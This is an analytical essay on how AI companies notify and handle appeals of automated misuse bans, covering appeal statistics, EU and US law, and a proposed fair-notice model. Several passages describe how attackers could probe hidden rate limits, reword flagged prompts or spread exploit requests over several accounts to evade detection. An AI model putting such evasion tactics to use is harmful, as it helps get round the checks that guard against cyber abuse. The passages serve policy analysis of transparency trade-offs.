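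In the OpenAI forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described receiving a cyber abuse warning about a day after using Codex to build a tool that exported account records between their company's own systems. The appeal failed, and the reply did not identify the prompt, the policy or what to avoid in future. The developer asked OpenAI to provide that information, not to weaken its protections. A later reply called the suggestion useful but gave no timeline.

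Two other forum threads, both titled *Account Deactivated*, suggest that some appeals get little scrutiny, though outsiders can't check either story. In one, OpenAI's support account acknowledged that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and the user replied that they had already appealed and received an automated rejection. In the other, a user quoted a July 2026 message that upheld OpenAI's decision "to issue a warning" and ruled out further appeals, although the user had lost the whole account.

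OpenAI gives much fuller explanations when it suspects its own software of a mistake. If a monitor detects that an Astra agent may have misread its instructions, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells the user to open the findings, compare them with what they intended, and continue if the agent's actions were safe. Some users, such as those on phones, don't get the details, but the findings show that OpenAI can explain at least some flags specifically. It has less reason to hide the explanation here because it treats the user as a possible victim of the error, not a suspect.

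### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it receives and the number of bans it overturns. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and later editions of the same report bring the figures up to June 2026:

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
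| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic reports that bans also rose, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Bans grew about 17-fold and successful appeals 42-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Identity checks, which began in April 2026, may also have given some people a new way to prove their case.

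These figures aren't enough to calculate a false positive rate. If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or about 0.4 percent of the total. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since someone running thousands of automated accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But Anthropic may also have rejected some honest people's appeals.

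OpenAI does not appear to publish worldwide totals for bans and appeals, although its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child safety reports. It reports some complaints for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures can't be read as numbers of bans.

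Large online platforms reverse many more decisions. The blog post *DSA appeals* calculates from official EU data that platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. Most of these complaints involved a handful of companies such as TikTok and Facebook, and disputes over a single deleted post are very different from disputes over a banned account. The comparison shows only that reversal rates can be higher than a few percent.

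### Whether explanations help attackers

The main argument for saying little is that attackers can learn the rules from explanations. If a company secretly limits each account to five exploit requests a day, an attacker can find the limit by making one request on the first day, two on the second, and so on, until a notice arrives after the sixth request on the sixth day. The attacker can then stay within the limit on every other account. If the notice also quoted the offending prompt, the attacker could reword it until no notice came.

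US banking law accepts this argument for one kind of secret, the suspicious activity report. A bank may not tell customers that it has filed one about them, so the baker with the cash deposits could be the subject of several and never find out.

The argument is weaker when a company uses it to justify a silent downgrade. An attacker can test for a downgrade by asking a few hard questions with known answers, but an honest student has no reason to do so. Honest users may therefore be less likely than attackers to notice the restriction.

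A company can also give reasons by category, such as "exploit development", "unsupported location" or "shared login", without revealing a threshold. Someone writing exploits to commit a crime learns almost nothing from the label "exploit development". The developer with the export tool would learn that the software may have mistaken a data migration for theft, and could explain the project. But a label would help an attacker who has split the work into harmless-looking steps, because it would reveal that the company had connected them.

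Delayed notice is better when an attacker could use immediate notices to work out which requests were flagged. The company could finish its investigation first or send notices at irregular intervals. But a student with an assignment due on Friday gains little from a notice the following month. A company should therefore delay notice only for a specific reason, such as an open investigation, and should set a date when it will send the notice even if that reason still applies.

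An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without showing it to the user. Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputes with social media companies under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law allows 90 days for a normal case, but the center's average has fallen to a few weeks. However, its reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. Because YouTube had sent it no content, the center had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes by the end of August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

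AI users get only part of this protection. OpenAI lets people in the EU challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Digital Services Act, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the law covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. ChatGPT will face more scrutiny from January 2027 because the European Commission has designated it a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists independent audits and data access for approved researchers among the new duties. These might reveal a pattern of wrongful restrictions, but they won't decide individual appeals.

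### Automated decisions under European law

Unlike the Mathews test, the GDPR binds private companies. Article 22 applies when a company uses only automated processing to make a decision that affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

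An automatic ban on a freelancer who needs the account for work would probably meet all the conditions, while a delay of a few seconds would not. The cases so far have concerned credit and driving work, so applying them to chatbot accounts is an inference.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, is a Court of Justice of the EU case about a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score but would not reveal how it weighed the factors, and it argued that its clients made the actual decisions. In practice, banks refused almost every applicant with a low score. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and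 the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

This reasoning fits AI access best when one company scores people and another acts on the score. If a verification company rated each applicant's fraud risk and an AI company rejected nearly everyone with a bad rating, the rating could itself be a decision under Article 22. The judgment also suggests that an AI company's bans may still fall under Article 22 if a human reviewer approves almost every flag.

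In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. It also ordered Ola to explain its use of fraud probability scores. Both companies objected that explanations would expose trade secrets, but the court gave more weight to the harm that unexplained automated decisions do to drivers.

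In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told CK that it had given certain data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that CK was creditworthy, contrary to the assessment.

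The court ruled that CK had a right to understand which personal data the agency had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. The court did not rule on whether losing such a cheap contract is a significant effect, but the case shows people can bring these disputes over services that cost less than a $20 chatbot subscription.

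Explaining what would have changed the result also helps attackers evade the scoring. For example, an attacker who is told "Two fewer exploit requests would have kept your account open" learns how many requests to avoid next time. A company could instead describe a change that an attacker would find hard to fake, such as proof that a client had authorized the security testing.

The judgment also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the user may see. The judgment rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. An AI company that wanted to protect its detection rules could therefore expect a case-by-case decision rather than a blanket exemption. The GDPR allows governments to pass laws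 that restrict these rights, and it mentions the security of a service as a possible reason to authorize automated decisions. But a company can't grant itself that authority in its terms of service.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, the article would list when automated decisions are allowed, and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a general permission. The change would make it easier for AI companies to defend automatic bans as necessary for the contract.

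The EU's member governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem less keen on the change. In February, the Council circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on October 21. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the institutions adopt a change, the existing Article 22 and the court's rulings on it still apply.

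### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring by companies and governments since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time using their social behavior or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

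Ordinary misuse scoring probably falls outside the ban. If a company limits someone's cybersecurity help because of their cybersecurity requests, the data and the restriction belong to the same setting. In a close parallel, the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept scoring customers for financial fraud if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate.

The ban could apply if a company used the score more broadly. An insurer that raised someone's premium because of an AI company's flag would be using the score in an unrelated setting. A permanent ban from all of an AI company's services over a few borderline questions might count as disproportionate. Keeping restrictions narrow therefore reduces a company's legal risk as well as the harm to honest users.

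### What US lenders have to explain

US lenders already have to explain decisions based on scores. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, such as "length of employment" or "unable to verify residence". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

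The duty also covers existing accounts, such as when a lender closes one person's credit card or worsens its terms. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency that supplied the report, so that the person can get a free copy and dispute errors.

Credit notice rules do not apply to chatbot subscriptions, but they show that companies can explain complicated scores to millions of people in a few words without publishing the formula. Even a lender that suspects fraud can give a reason such as "unable to verify residence", and an honest applicant can then supply the missing proof.

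A borrower who learns that they have too much debt can improve their credit score by paying some of it off, which makes them less risky to lend to. An attacker who learns that they made too many exploit requests can spread them over three accounts, which improves each account's score without reducing the danger. AI companies therefore have a better reason than lenders to keep numerical limits secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the general category of a violation or the fact that a restriction exists.

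### The student with the weaker model

Under the Mathews test, the student has a strong claim to be notified. Poor code and a late assignment are a moderate loss, and the flag is very likely wrong. Notifying the student would be almost no burden, and a real attacker could discover the downgrade anyway.

The student's legal protections depend on where they live. In the United States, no adverse-action rule covers the subscription, though someone who paid for a particular model might complain under consumer protection law that the company had misled them. In Germany, the student could argue that Article 22 applies, since software alone decided to restrict the account. The company would probably reply that slower progress on an assignment is not a significant effect, and it might win. If Article 22 does apply, the company would find it hard to justify not telling the student, who can't contest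 a decision they don't know about. The student could also ask for a copy of their personal data, which should in principle include flags on the account, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

A fair notice could be short: "Since Sunday, a smaller model has answered your cybersecurity requests because our systems flagged possible exploit development. This ends in 14 days unless we see new signs of misuse. You can request a review and send evidence that the work is authorized, such as a course outline." This notice includes the category of suspected misuse, the requests affected and the end date, but omits the number of flags and the detector that raised them.

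The student sends the course outline, and a reviewer who can overrule the software compares the outline with the flagged requests. If they match, the reviewer restores the better model. The reviewer also has to remove the flags from the account's record, or next week's assignment could trigger the same restriction sooner.
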